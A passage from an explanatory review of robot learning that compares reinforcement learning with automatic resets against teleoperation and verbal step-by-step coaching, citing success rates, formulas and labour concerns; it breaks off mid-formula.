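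The assistant succeeded in 92% of trials on the basketball task and 89% on the chicken task. After 30 demonstrations and practice runs, the number used in the workload study, the trained policy scored 90% and 86%, so there was little reason to prefer it to the assistant. With 80, it reached 98% and 94%. Such an assistant makes the larger number practical, provided that the vision models can recognise the object and that a shifted copy of one movement is enough to complete the task.

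### Restoring the scene

None of these correction systems puts the objects back after a success. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes resets that a general-purpose model plans for each scene, resets programmed in advance, and resets that the robot learns. Planning handles unexpected arrangements better, while a program takes fewer resources to run. Any of these resets can fail, and if a failure goes unnoticed, the next attempt starts from the wrong arrangement and enters the training data with the wrong label. The survey therefore recommends checking the scene before each attempt.

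A script was enough to reset the memory card, but Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) warn in *Self-Improving Robots* that scripted resets generally take time to write and produce brittle behaviour.

Simply resetting less often does not solve the problem, as Zhu and colleagues found with a simulated hand. Stanford AI Lab's *self improving robots*, a blog post about this line of research, gives another example, in which a simulated fish swam to a target and its average return fell when episodes were lengthened from 1,000 steps to 100,000.

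### Learning to do and undo a task

MEDAL++, a system by Sharma and colleagues, uses two policies. The forward policy does the task, such as hanging a cloth on a hook, and the backward policy undoes it. The policies alternate, each running for a fixed number of steps.

The backward policy learns to bring the robot to states like those along the demonstrated path, not to one exact starting arrangement, so the forward policy starts at varying distances from the goal. This spreads practice over the whole task, much as the handover between guide and learner does in Uchendu and colleagues' method. Zhu and colleagues' earlier system instead rewarded the second policy for reaching unfamiliar states, which can take the robot further and further from the goal in a large workspace.

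Both policies learn from classifiers, so nobody has to program a reward. For the backward policy, a classifier C estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrations rather than from the robot's own practice, and the reward is

r(s) = −log(1 − C(s))

A state that the classifier scores at 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3, and one scored at 0.1 gets about 0.1. The forward policy's reward uses the same formula, but its classifier detects the last few states of each demonstration, when the task is done.

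The operator used a game controller to demonstrate doing each task 50 times and undoing it 50 times. Each time the operator undid the task, the scene was ready for the next demonstration of doing it, which avoided some resets. The robot then practised for 10 to 30 hours. The table compares the best policy from that practice with the best behaviour cloning policy, over 50 trials each.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | MEDAL++ |
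|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube, unfamiliar starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The robot improved most on starting positions that were missing from the demonstrations but came up in practice. It also learned to try again after a missed grasp, whereas the cloned policy often carried on with the memorised motion.

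With MEDAL++, people reset the scene throughout the first half hour to give the robot varied experience, and then about once an hour on average. At times they left it alone for several hours. A 30-hour run would therefore need roughly 30 visits, which is little work per hour of practice. HIL-SERL needs close supervision, but it usually finishes training in one to two and a half hours and reaches far higher success rates on its own tasks. MEDAL++ therefore demands less concentration from the operator but more robot time and twice as many kinds of demonstration. Parallel computation would shorten its runs, since the robot recorded only about 3.5 steps a second while its controller could manage ten.

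Some of the hourly resets were needed only to keep the training data varied. The robot kept returning to one situation that it could have left, so a person had to intervene. PAINT would miss this problem because its calls for help depend on whether a state is reversible.

A robot can also learn when to reset. *CRONOS* compares a rule that restores the scene only when the robot can't recover with a policy that learns resetting as an extra task. The learned policy needs no separate reset program but uses up some of the robot's practice.

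### Practising whatever the scene allows

When a robot learns more than two tasks, the end of one can serve as the start of several others. Telrandhe and Sharma describe how Gupta and colleagues chose tasks that reset one another and trained a robot hand for over 60 hours without a human reset.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, extend the idea to a pretrained VLA model. They point out that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skills it was meant to learn. Their system, FIND, picks a task that the current scene permits instead of resetting the scene. If a cube is in the bowl, for instance, the robot can practise taking it out.

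A vision-language model looks at the table and identifies which tasks from a fixed list are possible. The computer then picks one at random, weighting each by 1 − p, where p is the task's success rate over its last 20 attempts. If three tasks are possible and succeed 90%, 50% and 30% of the time, the robot practises them with probabilities of 8%, 38% and 54%. A small minimum weight ensures that the robot still practises tasks it has mastered. The vision-language model compares pictures from before and after each attempt to decide whether it succeeded. In tests, the chosen model judged all 100 pairs of pictures correctly and correctly identified the possible tasks in 96 of 100 scenes.

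The robot leaves the VLA model unchanged and learns a residual correction to it, which it applies only where the critic predicts an improvement. The average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs on eight tasks.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times:

- 21 times, the robot had dropped an object in a position that it couldn't handle, such as a mug at an awkward angle.
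- Seven times, objects had become difficult to separate.
- Twice, an object was out of reach.

Rescues came every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without one was 48 minutes. An operator could do other work but had to stay nearby. Most rescues followed ordinary fumbles that were rare in the VLA model's training data, so a model trained on more recoveries might need fewer.

FIND required no human labels during practice, but Fang and colleagues first collected 400 demonstrations, 50 for each task. They also wrote the task list, specified when each task is possible and chose four pairs of tasks that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. A task that uses something up, such as cutting a vegetable, can't be undone, so someone would have to supply a new vegetable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends reporting all such support, including fixed fallback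 behaviour and interventions that block the robot's actions.

### Practising only the difficult part

A long task may need help at only one or two points. Suppose it has four stages, three of which succeed 95% of the time and one only 40%. The robot completes the whole task about 34% of the time. Raising the weak stage to 80% would double this to 69%, while making the other three perfect would raise it only to 40%.

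*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARTS, a system that concentrates practice on the weak stages of a task. A pretrained VLA model performs the whole task, and a small residual policy corrects it at each difficult stage. Each attempt at a stage has its own reward, so a good grasp is still rewarded if the robot later fails to insert the object. A difficult stage can begin before the visible failure. For example, a robot may pick up an earbud securely but at an angle that makes it hard to put in its case.

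Practising a single stage also leaves less to reset. If the robot fails and the starting conditions still hold, it tries again immediately. If it succeeds, a program may only need to lower the object and release it. According to Su and colleagues' own comparison, three other recent methods for improving pretrained robots all rely on a person for resets.

Two AI coding agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote the programs that decide when to use a residual policy, whether an attempt has succeeded and how to reset. The average success rate rose from 32% to 61% on two tasks with a two-armed robot, and from 50% to 95% on one task with a single arm. The robots practiced for tens of minutes per task on average. With the same amount of robot practice, the success rate was more than 25% higher than with existing methods.

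Nobody had to correct the robot's actions or switch between policies while it practised. Before that, a person had to watch the robot fail, identify the difficult stages and write down where each one starts, what counts as success and which movements the residual policy may change. People also recorded a few demonstrations of each stage and reviewed the agents' programs on labelled attempts. For the earbuds, a person kept checking the success labels during training, and people reset any scene that the robot couldn't. This work is less tedious than steering a robot, but it requires someone who can diagnose a policy, which a household user probably couldn't do.

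NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, a system in which software agents improve robot policies, also needs automatic resets and automatic checks of the results for each task before the agents can start. For threading a zip tie, one vision model finds the strap and its head, and a second outlines them. The software then checks in each camera view whether enough of the strap has passed through the head.

### Training without an operator

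Guidance can also come from people who aren't controlling a robot. DGAC, a method that learns from human videos, raised success from 40% to 81% on seven tasks without intervention. Making a video also takes time, but people generally work faster with their own hands than through a robot, as Maric and colleagues found with drawing.

In *Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent develops the policy without human demonstrations of the task. It builds a simulated environment, generates data there, trains a policy and repeats the process until the policy is ready for the real robot. The agent's slow reasoning happens only during development, so the finished policy can react quickly. *Cléo* describes policies for precise manipulation and for several arms working together.

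Resets take no human effort in a simulator. Telrandhe and Sharma cite OmniReset, a simulation method that starts practice from as many different arrangements as possible. Its policies worked on real hardware without further training and kept retrying after failures. But someone still has to test simulation-trained policies on the real robot and put the objects back.

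## Compared with teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through every movement instead of letting it practise. Companies either have an operator do the job through the robot for as long as the job lasts, or have operators record many runs for a policy to copy, after which the robot works alone.

### Doing the work through the robot

Prosper Robotics, a London startup, trains its robots in a mock kitchen. In 2025, a team of gamers in the Philippines wore virtual-reality headsets throughout the day to control its prototype, according to HeraldNet's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls*. Many public demonstrations also use remote control. In UGA's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said at a Boston trade show in May 2026 that most of the humanoids people see are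 either remotely controlled or following very specific paths and chores.

Teleoperation suits small jobs better than large ones because the labour per repetition never decreases. Inserting a memory card by teleoperation takes about ten seconds. HIL-SERL's operator spent about 100 minutes on example images, demonstrations and supervision, enough time to teleoperate about 600 insertions, not counting resets. Training the robot therefore makes sense for a batch of 10,000 cards but makes little sense for 50.

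In a home, remote control also affects privacy. The operator has to watch the robot's camera images to steer it, so a stranger sees the rooms where it works, and the company may want to keep the recordings as training data. A policy that runs on the robot doesn't need to send images to anyone, but a remote supervisor who responds to its requests for help still has to see the images.

### Two ways to copy a person

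Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes behaviour cloning as the same kind of learning that produces language models, with robot movements in place of text. In its simplest form, it adjusts the policy π to reduce the average squared error between the policy's actions and the operator's over all N recorded steps:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here sᵢ is a recorded state and aᵢ is the action the operator took in that state. Once the recordings exist, training needs no reward, critic or robot.

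Training a policy to minimize squared error works poorly when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose half the recordings pass an obstacle 2 cm to the left and half pass it 2 cm to the right. Going straight ahead gives an average squared error of 4, while passing on either side gives 8, so the policy learns to hit the obstacle. Diffusion Policy, a popular alternative, starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a sequence of actions, so it can produce either route without averaging them.

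Many current policies also predict a sequence of actions at once. ACT can output 100 actions, or about three seconds of movement at 30 actions a second. It then predicts only a handful of times per attempt instead of hundreds, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. But if it carries out the whole sequence before using a new observation, it can't react to a card that tilts in the meantime.

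HG-DAgger adds corrections to behaviour cloning:

1. The operator records some demonstrations, and the computer trains a first policy on them.
2. The robot runs this policy while the operator watches and takes over whenever it performs poorly.
3. The computer adds the operator's states and actions from each takeover to the demonstrations.
4. It trains the policy on the enlarged collection with the same imitation loss, and the robot tries again.

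For the operator, HG-DAgger feels much like HIL-SERL. But HG-DAgger doesn't train on the robot's own actions, so the robot learns nothing when it happens to find a quicker way to seat the card.

### Imitation and RL with matched human data

Luo and colleagues compared imitation with RL on twelve tasks. For ten of them, they gave HG-DAgger, the imitation method, as many demonstrations and episodes as HIL-SERL, the RL method, and aimed for a similar number of interventions per episode. Over the twelve tasks, imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average and RL in 100%. The average completion time was 9.6 seconds for imitation and 5.4 seconds for RL. The table shows seven of the ten matched tasks, each of which HIL-SERL completed in all 100 trials.

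| Task | HG-DAgger's success | HG-DAgger's time | HIL-SERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a cable into a clip | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
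| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The other two tasks, whipping out a Jenga block and flipping an object, don't suit live corrections. Luo and colleagues trained the imitation policies for these tasks on 50 and 200 plain demonstrations respectively, more than HIL-SERL usually gets. The policies succeeded in 8% and 46% of trials. Without these two tasks, the imitation average rises to 54.2%.

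Imitation was nearly good enough for the cable clip and would be adequate for some uses of the drive and the handover, but moderate success rates on individual steps multiply to a much lower rate over a longer job. To assemble an IKEA shelf, Luo and colleagues ran three policies in sequence and allowed each up to two attempts. Tested separately, HG-DAgger's policies had succeeded 77%, 79% and 35% of the time. If every attempt had been independent, they would have assembled about half the shelves correctly. They assembled one of ten, probably because a poorly placed panel made the next one harder to fit. HIL-SERL's policies assembled all ten.

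Luo and colleagues attribute the gap between RL and HG-DAgger to exploration. The RL robot learns from its own failures, while the HG-DAgger robot learns only from the operator's corrections, which vary in quality. HG-DAgger's intervention rate did not fall steadily, so the operator kept working just as hard. Discounting, which favors finishing sooner, explains the difference in speed. The two methods took almost the same time (3.9 and 3.8 seconds) on flipping, a task that leaves little room for hesitation.

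The main reservation is that Luo and colleagues ran the imitation baselines themselves, with the same kind of robot, tasks and operators they had used to develop HIL-SERL. In the SiLRI experiments, where objects were spread over a larger area, HG-DAgger did at least as well as HIL-SERL on all four tasks when nobody disturbed the scene. RL's advantage therefore seems to depend on whether the robot has enough time to cover the states it will meet.

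### How far more recordings help

More demonstrations did not close the gap in object flipping, where Luo and colleagues increased the number used for behaviour cloning from 20 to 200 and success went from 47% to 46%. With 100 trials per policy, a ten-point improvement could have gone unnoticed, but a large one could not. Diffusion Policy reached 56% with the same 200 recordings. On the memory card task, behaviour cloning with 200 plain demonstrations succeeded 12% of the time, well below HG-DAgger's 29%. This fits the earlier finding that corrections cover situations that smooth demonstrations miss.

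Other tasks respond much better to teleoperated demonstrations. Stanford (2024) reported that Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms, could learn a task in a set environment from about 50 teleoperated runs. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured the effect of the number of demonstrations more closely, using a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One operator recorded all the demonstrations, at about 17 seconds each. Cowling trained two pretrained VLA models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, and two policies that learned the task from scratch, ACT and Diffusion Policy, on increasing numbers of demonstrations. Cowling repeated the training several times per setting and tested each policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

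| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 40% |

ACT succeeded 1 time in 40 with 12 demonstrations and 37 times in 40 with 100. Recordings from the robot's joints and wrist camera show that with 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed the gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it generally reached the ball but often lost it. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 episodes and delivered nearly every ball it carried.

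This may explain why extra recordings helped here but not with flipping. The ball was in a different place in each new demonstration, so the policy learned to reach more places. A flip is largely one practised movement, so another recording of it adds little. Gripping a felt ball also takes less precision than inserting a memory card into its slot.

The 100 demonstrations amount to about 28 minutes of motion, less than HIL-SERL's hour or more of close supervision. But ACT failed in 7–12% of trials with 100 or 200 demonstrations. RL could perhaps remove those failures, but Cowling's study did not include it.

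Some of the table's irregularities have causes other than the number of demonstrations. The recordings began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy learned to copy the pause, so the arm never started in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling cut the pause from the recordings, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, and the table shows these later results. With SmolVLA, which learned from the uncut recordings, the arm never started in 94 of 200 episodes.

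The choice of which weights to train had an even larger effect. When Cowling adjusted only 0.07% of π0.5's weights through small add-on layers, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes. When he retrained the whole part of the model that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200. Someone who had tried only the add-on layers would probably have blamed the model or recorded more demonstrations, but neither the model nor the number of demonstrations was the problem.

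The study covers one task, and the operator who scored the trials knew which policy was running. Each success rate comes from 20 to 50 episodes, so ACT's lead over π0.5 at 100 and 200 demonstrations could be due to chance. Training length was also fixed, so training on 200 demonstrations repeated each one about 17 times less often than training on 12. The plateaus could therefore be due to too little training rather than enough data.

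A follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), makes that explanation less likely for ACT. ACT's prediction error on held-out demonstrations came within 2% of its final value after 20,000 to 40,000 of 100,000 training steps, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Only Diffusion Policy, when trained on 100 or 200 demonstrations, was still improving when training stopped. Prediction error isn't the same as success on the robot, though.

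More demonstrations may also improve performance only under ordinary conditions. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), ACT copied an expert that could do a task at various speeds. With more demonstrations, it succeeded more often at normal speed but hardly more often at double speed, even though the demonstrations included that speed.

### Large pretrained policies

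Cowling's results with few recordings show the benefit of pretraining. With 25 demonstrations, or about seven minutes of motion, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time and ACT 28%. Pretraining on teleoperation data from other tasks and robots had already taught π0.5 much of what it needed to reach and grasp.

That earlier work is extensive. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, trained a later model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, so every 10,000 hours represents at least five years of one person's work. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, then improved this model through practice, using a method called RECAP. After the model has learned a task from demonstrations, RECAP repeats these steps:

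1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert operator steps in to correct mistakes.
2. A value network learns to predict V, which is minus the number of steps left until success. Failed attempts get a large negative value.
3. For each recorded action, the computer calculates the advantage A = R + V(later) − V(now), where R is −1 for every step between the two moments.
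4. If A exceeds a threshold for the task, the action gets the label "positive", and otherwise "negative". Operators' corrections always get "positive".
5. The model trains on all the data, with the labels as an extra input. When it later works alone, the input is always "positive".

Suppose the value network predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the forecast. If the network instead predicts 180 steps at that point, the advantage is −30. The model imitates both movements, but it learns to tell them apart and can then reproduce the better kind. Practice data enters training in much the same form as a demonstration, which makes the method practical for very large models.

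On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and others assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

The robots practiced far more than in HIL-SERL. For box assembly, each of two rounds took 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. If every attempt lasted the ten minutes allowed in testing, the two rounds would total 320 hours of robot time. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Folding T-shirts and shorts took two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections, and output per hour rose by half.

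In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the demonstration-trained policy often got this wrong. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations, raised success to 97%. Practice can therefore remove a specific recurring error from a large model without a person demonstrating the right movement. Amin and colleagues regard corrections as a remedy for large mistakes. In their experience, taking over disrupts the attempt, even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and corrections don't improve finer points such as overall speed.

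RECAP labels every correction "positive", assuming that experts always correct well. The *ROVE* experiments suggest that this assumption is unreliable when the operator starts a takeover clumsily. Amin and colleagues also relied on people to judge attempts and reset the scene, so RECAP reduces the need for demonstrations much more than the need for supervision.

Other developers have also used RECAP. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to a different model for humanoids that work in shops, and trains that model on teleoperated runs, the robot's own successes, and recoveries made by humans.

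In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026), Physical Intelligence trained a single general model on demonstrations, interventions, videos of people and data from earlier models' practice, including failures. Each recording is labeled with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. In use, the model is prompted for high quality, no mistakes and a speed near the fastest in the data.

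Without further training on individual tasks, π0.7 matched the separate RECAP-trained models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at laundry and boxes. It did worse on all these tasks when Ai and colleagues left out either the labels or the practice data. π0.7 learned by imitation, but much of the behaviour it copied came from robots that had practised.

The model also folded a T-shirt, without new demonstrations, on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. It did about as well as expert operators who were steering that robot through the task for the first time.

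### Where teleoperation has the advantage

Recording demonstrations avoids several problems that make RL hard to set up. Nobody has to define success as a reward, so the robot has no faulty reward to exploit. The robot also learns the operator's method, such as fitting a vent lid edge-first.

A person also controls every movement during recording, so the robot doesn't explore at random near fragile parts. But it can still hit things when the policy runs by itself. In Cowling's tests, the arm hit the basket, the table or a camera in 48 of 1,340 episodes. The task used felt balls on a table, where collisions do little damage.

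Recordings also remain useful after the task is over, because they can be used to train later general models. HIL-SERL, by contrast, produces a policy for inserting one card and a classifier for recognising that card in its slot, neither of which helps much with a different task such as folding a towel. π0.7 shows that practice data can be reused too, if someone labels how well each attempt went.

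It is less clear how much more teleoperation the field needs. Song and colleagues observe that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law like those for language and images, largely because physical data are so expensive to collect. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate movements hard to record. As he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful.

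Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, argues that teleoperation can't succeed through scale alone. He estimates that teleoperation datasets are less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of those used to train language and vision models, and expects every new shelf, door handle or package to require new demonstrations. He considers a system that needs fresh human input for anything new to be a labour system, and proposes RL in simulation instead.

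Rudin runs Flexion, which sells a platform for that, and the company trained one of its own humanoids partly by teleoperation. His claim about new variations is too strong for current models, since π0.7 folded laundry on an unfamiliar robot and worked in kitchens it had never seen. But it is fair of him to ask companies in the industry to show that the human input per robot falls over time. They could start by reporting intervention rates and takeover counts, as researchers do for individual tasks.

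### The people who supply the data

Commercial demand has turned recording into a job. Potter describes large data-collection factories where people do nothing but teleoperate robots. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, reports that China's robotics industry is mobilising large numbers of people to collect data. Rudin says companies recruit mainly in lower-wage economies.

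Teleoperation can be monotonous. Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco startup Encord, who can spend eight hours a day steering robot arms to pour a cup of coffee. He checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He says the repetition can cause some discomfort. The workload studies of teaching devices lasted minutes or hours, so their scores provide little evidence about a job like his.

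Reinforcement learning would not necessarily spare the operator the tedious work of resetting the task. A robot that practised pouring might need only 20 or 30 demonstrations, but someone would still have to empty the mug after every attempt, unless the robot learned to do that too.

Some companies now film people at work instead of having them operate robots, which is cheaper but can involve workers who never agreed to help train robots. In October 2026, NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* reported on a textile factory in Karur, India, where Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons six days a week, from about nine to six, for $90 a month, or roughly 40 cents an hour. She had been told to wear a camera three times, and learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings were for training robots to take over her job.

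## Compared with step-by-step instruction

A person who can't steer a robot arm may still know what it should do next. Step-by-step instruction can be a program of fixed steps, a spoken or typed command for each step, or a verbal correction that the robot stores and learns from.

### A program of fixed steps

Physical Intelligence describes industrial robots as narrow specialists that engineers program for repetitive motions in choreographed settings. If every cable arrives in the same clamp at the same angle, a robot can plug it in without training by following a list of positions and gripper commands. But it will continue through the list even if the cable slips out of the gripper.

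A fixed order of commands causes problems even when the robot has learned the individual movements. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) taught a two-armed robot to pack a sponge, a marker pen and a tape holder into a small plastic bag, with a learned model choosing each command. When they replaced the model with the best fixed sequence they had seen the robot follow, performance fell by up to 30%, because a fixed sequence can't respond to a failed step.

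A planner can work out the order of steps instead, given the conditions that must hold before and after each one. For example, the gripper must be holding the plug before inserting it. Engineers often write these conditions by hand for each environment, and planning a large problem can take tens to hundreds of seconds. *SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng et al., 2025) learns the conditions from recordings. Its software splits each recording where an object starts or stops moving. It then records the gripper's position relative to the object, and the object's final position relative to its surroundings, such as a cup's position in a sink. These relative positions become the conditions, and the movements that lead to them become reusable skills.

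A real arm learned 11 of these steps from five minutes of recorded play and could then carry out 12-step tasks. The person specifies only the goal, and the planner chooses the steps and replans in under a tenth of a second when something goes wrong. In simulation, the method succeeded in 85% of trials on 12 single-step tasks.

The five minutes were robot demonstrations, not just video, and the system also needs the position and angle of every relevant object throughout. This approach suits a rigid plug, but a loose cable has no single position and angle to track.

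### Commands that a person can override

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes how a robot can divide the work of following an instruction. A high-level policy looks at the scene and the overall task and picks an intermediate command, and a low-level policy turns that command into movements. If the commands are ordinary phrases, a person can replace them by speaking. Shi and colleagues' robot works as follows:

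1. Every four seconds, the high-level model examines recent camera images and picks a command, such as "pick up the sponge".
2. The low-level policy moves the arms accordingly.
3. If the robot goes wrong, the person says "stop" and gives a correction, such as "move to the left". The correction replaces the model's command and goes straight to the low-level policy.
4. The computer stores the correction with the camera images, including those from the previous two seconds to allow for the person's reaction time.
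5. After a round of corrections, the computer retrains the high-level model on the original data and the corrections together. The low-level policy stays the same.

This is HG-DAgger with phrases in place of movements. The training loss for each stored phrase is −log p, where p is the probability the high-level model gives the phrase. If the model gives "move to the left" a probability of 5% in that situation, the loss is 3.0. Raising the probability to 60% cuts the loss to 0.5, and the robot is likely to correct itself next time.

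Before any corrections, the robot packed one object in 65% of trials, two in 20% and all three in none. Live corrections raised these rates by 25 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the robot's rates without live corrections were 20 to 45 points above the original ones. It also began giving itself commands such as "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp. Performance on two other tasks, making trail mix and cleaning a plate, improved by 15 to 25 points after retraining.

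Even with a person correcting it live, the robot packed all three objects in at most half the trials. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress requires a better low-level policy.

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used much smaller steps, such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right". The model first predicts one of these phrases from the task and the camera image, then predicts the movement from the phrase, the task and the image. The same phrase produces different movements in different scenes. For instance, when the robot reaches for a napkin, "move arm forward" also tilts the arm slightly. Software generated more than 2,500 different phrases for the 100,000 training demonstrations by naming the largest components of each recorded movement, so nobody had to write them.

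On eight difficult tasks, including opening and closing a jar, RT-H succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 25% for RT-2, a similar model that doesn't use the phrases. An operator then corrected RT-H by typing phrases or pressing shortcut keys. Training on 30 corrected episodes per task raised its success rate to 63%. Training RT-2 on the same number of episodes with teleoperated corrections lowered its success rate to 13%.

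Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the teleoperated movements differed too much from those RT-2 had learned, whereas the typed corrections only selected among movements RT-H could already make. The two kinds of correction were applied to different starting policies, so the comparison isn't quite even. There was also only one round of training, so the result doesn't show that teleoperated corrections are generally harmful.

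### Coaching a robot through an unfamiliar task

Shi and colleagues' robot had already been trained on many demonstrations of the tasks on which people corrected it. In 2026, Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data: loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. When told only to load the sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step commands such as "open the air fryer". The tasks weren't entirely new to the model, because its training data included similar appliances in videos of people and in other groups' recordings.

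Ai and colleagues then used the coaching commands to train a high-level model. On five unfamiliar tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with a live coach, without more teleoperated data. Coaching doesn't improve the movements themselves, unlike the practice that Amin and colleagues used with an earlier model. Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks and often above 90% on familiar ones.

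Words alone can leave out necessary details. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. So a second model generates images of what the robot's cameras should show once the step is complete, and π0.7 uses them along with the command. The images improved its performance on the coached tasks. They also helped when a command conflicted with patterns in the robot's training data. The data showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave, and the images were critical to getting the robot to do the reverse.

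The coach can also be software. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an unmodified vision-language model to coach simulated robots. The model uses the camera images to pick the first unfinished step from a short list written for the task. If the robot completes the task, the system replaces the coach's commands in the recording with the original instruction and trains the robot's policy on the edited recording. After this training, the robot no longer needs a coach.

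Tao and colleagues argue that a stalled robot often has the skill to perform the next step but fails to identify it. They restored the simulator to 500 moments at which two robot models had stalled and let each model continue. Naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it within 320 time steps, a gain of 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%. Rewording the overall instruction made little difference, so the content of the command mattered. But in most cases the robot still didn't complete the step after being told what it was. In some of those cases, it may have needed more time or a better grasp rather than a clearer instruction.

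Over 18 long tasks, training on coached successes raised the robot's success rate without a coach from 47.4% to 56.8% when the coach had used camera images, and to 59.3% when the coach had received a text description of the scene. Training on the same amount of data from the robot's own unaided successes raised the rate to 51.9%.

Constant coaching without further training, however, lowered success to 41.9%. The coached robot completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed alone, so it must have failed about 43% of those it had completed alone. Some of these new failures are due to chance variation between attempts, but they suggest that a coach should stay quiet while the robot is doing well.

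Software was a much worse coach in 2024. When Shi and colleagues tried GPT-4V as the high-level model, it usually misjudged the scene after two or three sensible commands. For instance, it would tell the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. Tao and colleagues' coach had an easier job because it only had to choose among a task's few main steps.

### Turning movements into words

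Nudging a robot is often easier than describing the nudge. In HiL-DAFT, a system presented in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the operator corrects the robot with a 3D mouse and software writes a phrase describing the correction. The software adds up the movement over five time steps, or half a second, and names every direction in which the total exceeds 1 mm. A correction of 3 mm to the right, 2 mm forward and 0.4 mm up becomes "move right and forward".

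The main policy learns from the operator's movements and from RL. A second network learns to adjust that policy's output to match the phrases, so a person can later correct the robot in words. The robot had to stand a bolt upright, pick it up and fit it into a partly hidden slot. After 101 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 25 trials of each step. A version without the second network averaged an 86.7% success rate after 128 minutes.

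Jin and colleagues credit the language for the faster learning, but a simple rule produces the phrases from the operator's movements, so they contain no new information about the correction. The second network may have helped for some other reason. An operator could also give verbal corrections during testing, so the success rates may partly reflect the operator's help.

The robot completed all three steps for a single bolt in nine of ten trials, but completed all 12 steps for four bolts in a row in only five of ten. Most of the decline came from small alignment errors at the slot, which the robot's cameras couldn't see clearly. Phrases such as "move right" leave out rotation and distance, so the same phrase can mean 2 mm or 20 mm.

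### Telling the robot what matters

A verbal correction can also explain what matters in the task. If a robot carries coffee over a laptop, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" makes clear that it should avoid the laptop, while a demonstration of a better route doesn't show whether the person wanted it to avoid the laptop, stay near the table edge or keep away from a bowl.

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a study from MIT and New York University, uses such remarks to edit the robot's reward. The reward for a movement is a weighted sum:

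R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

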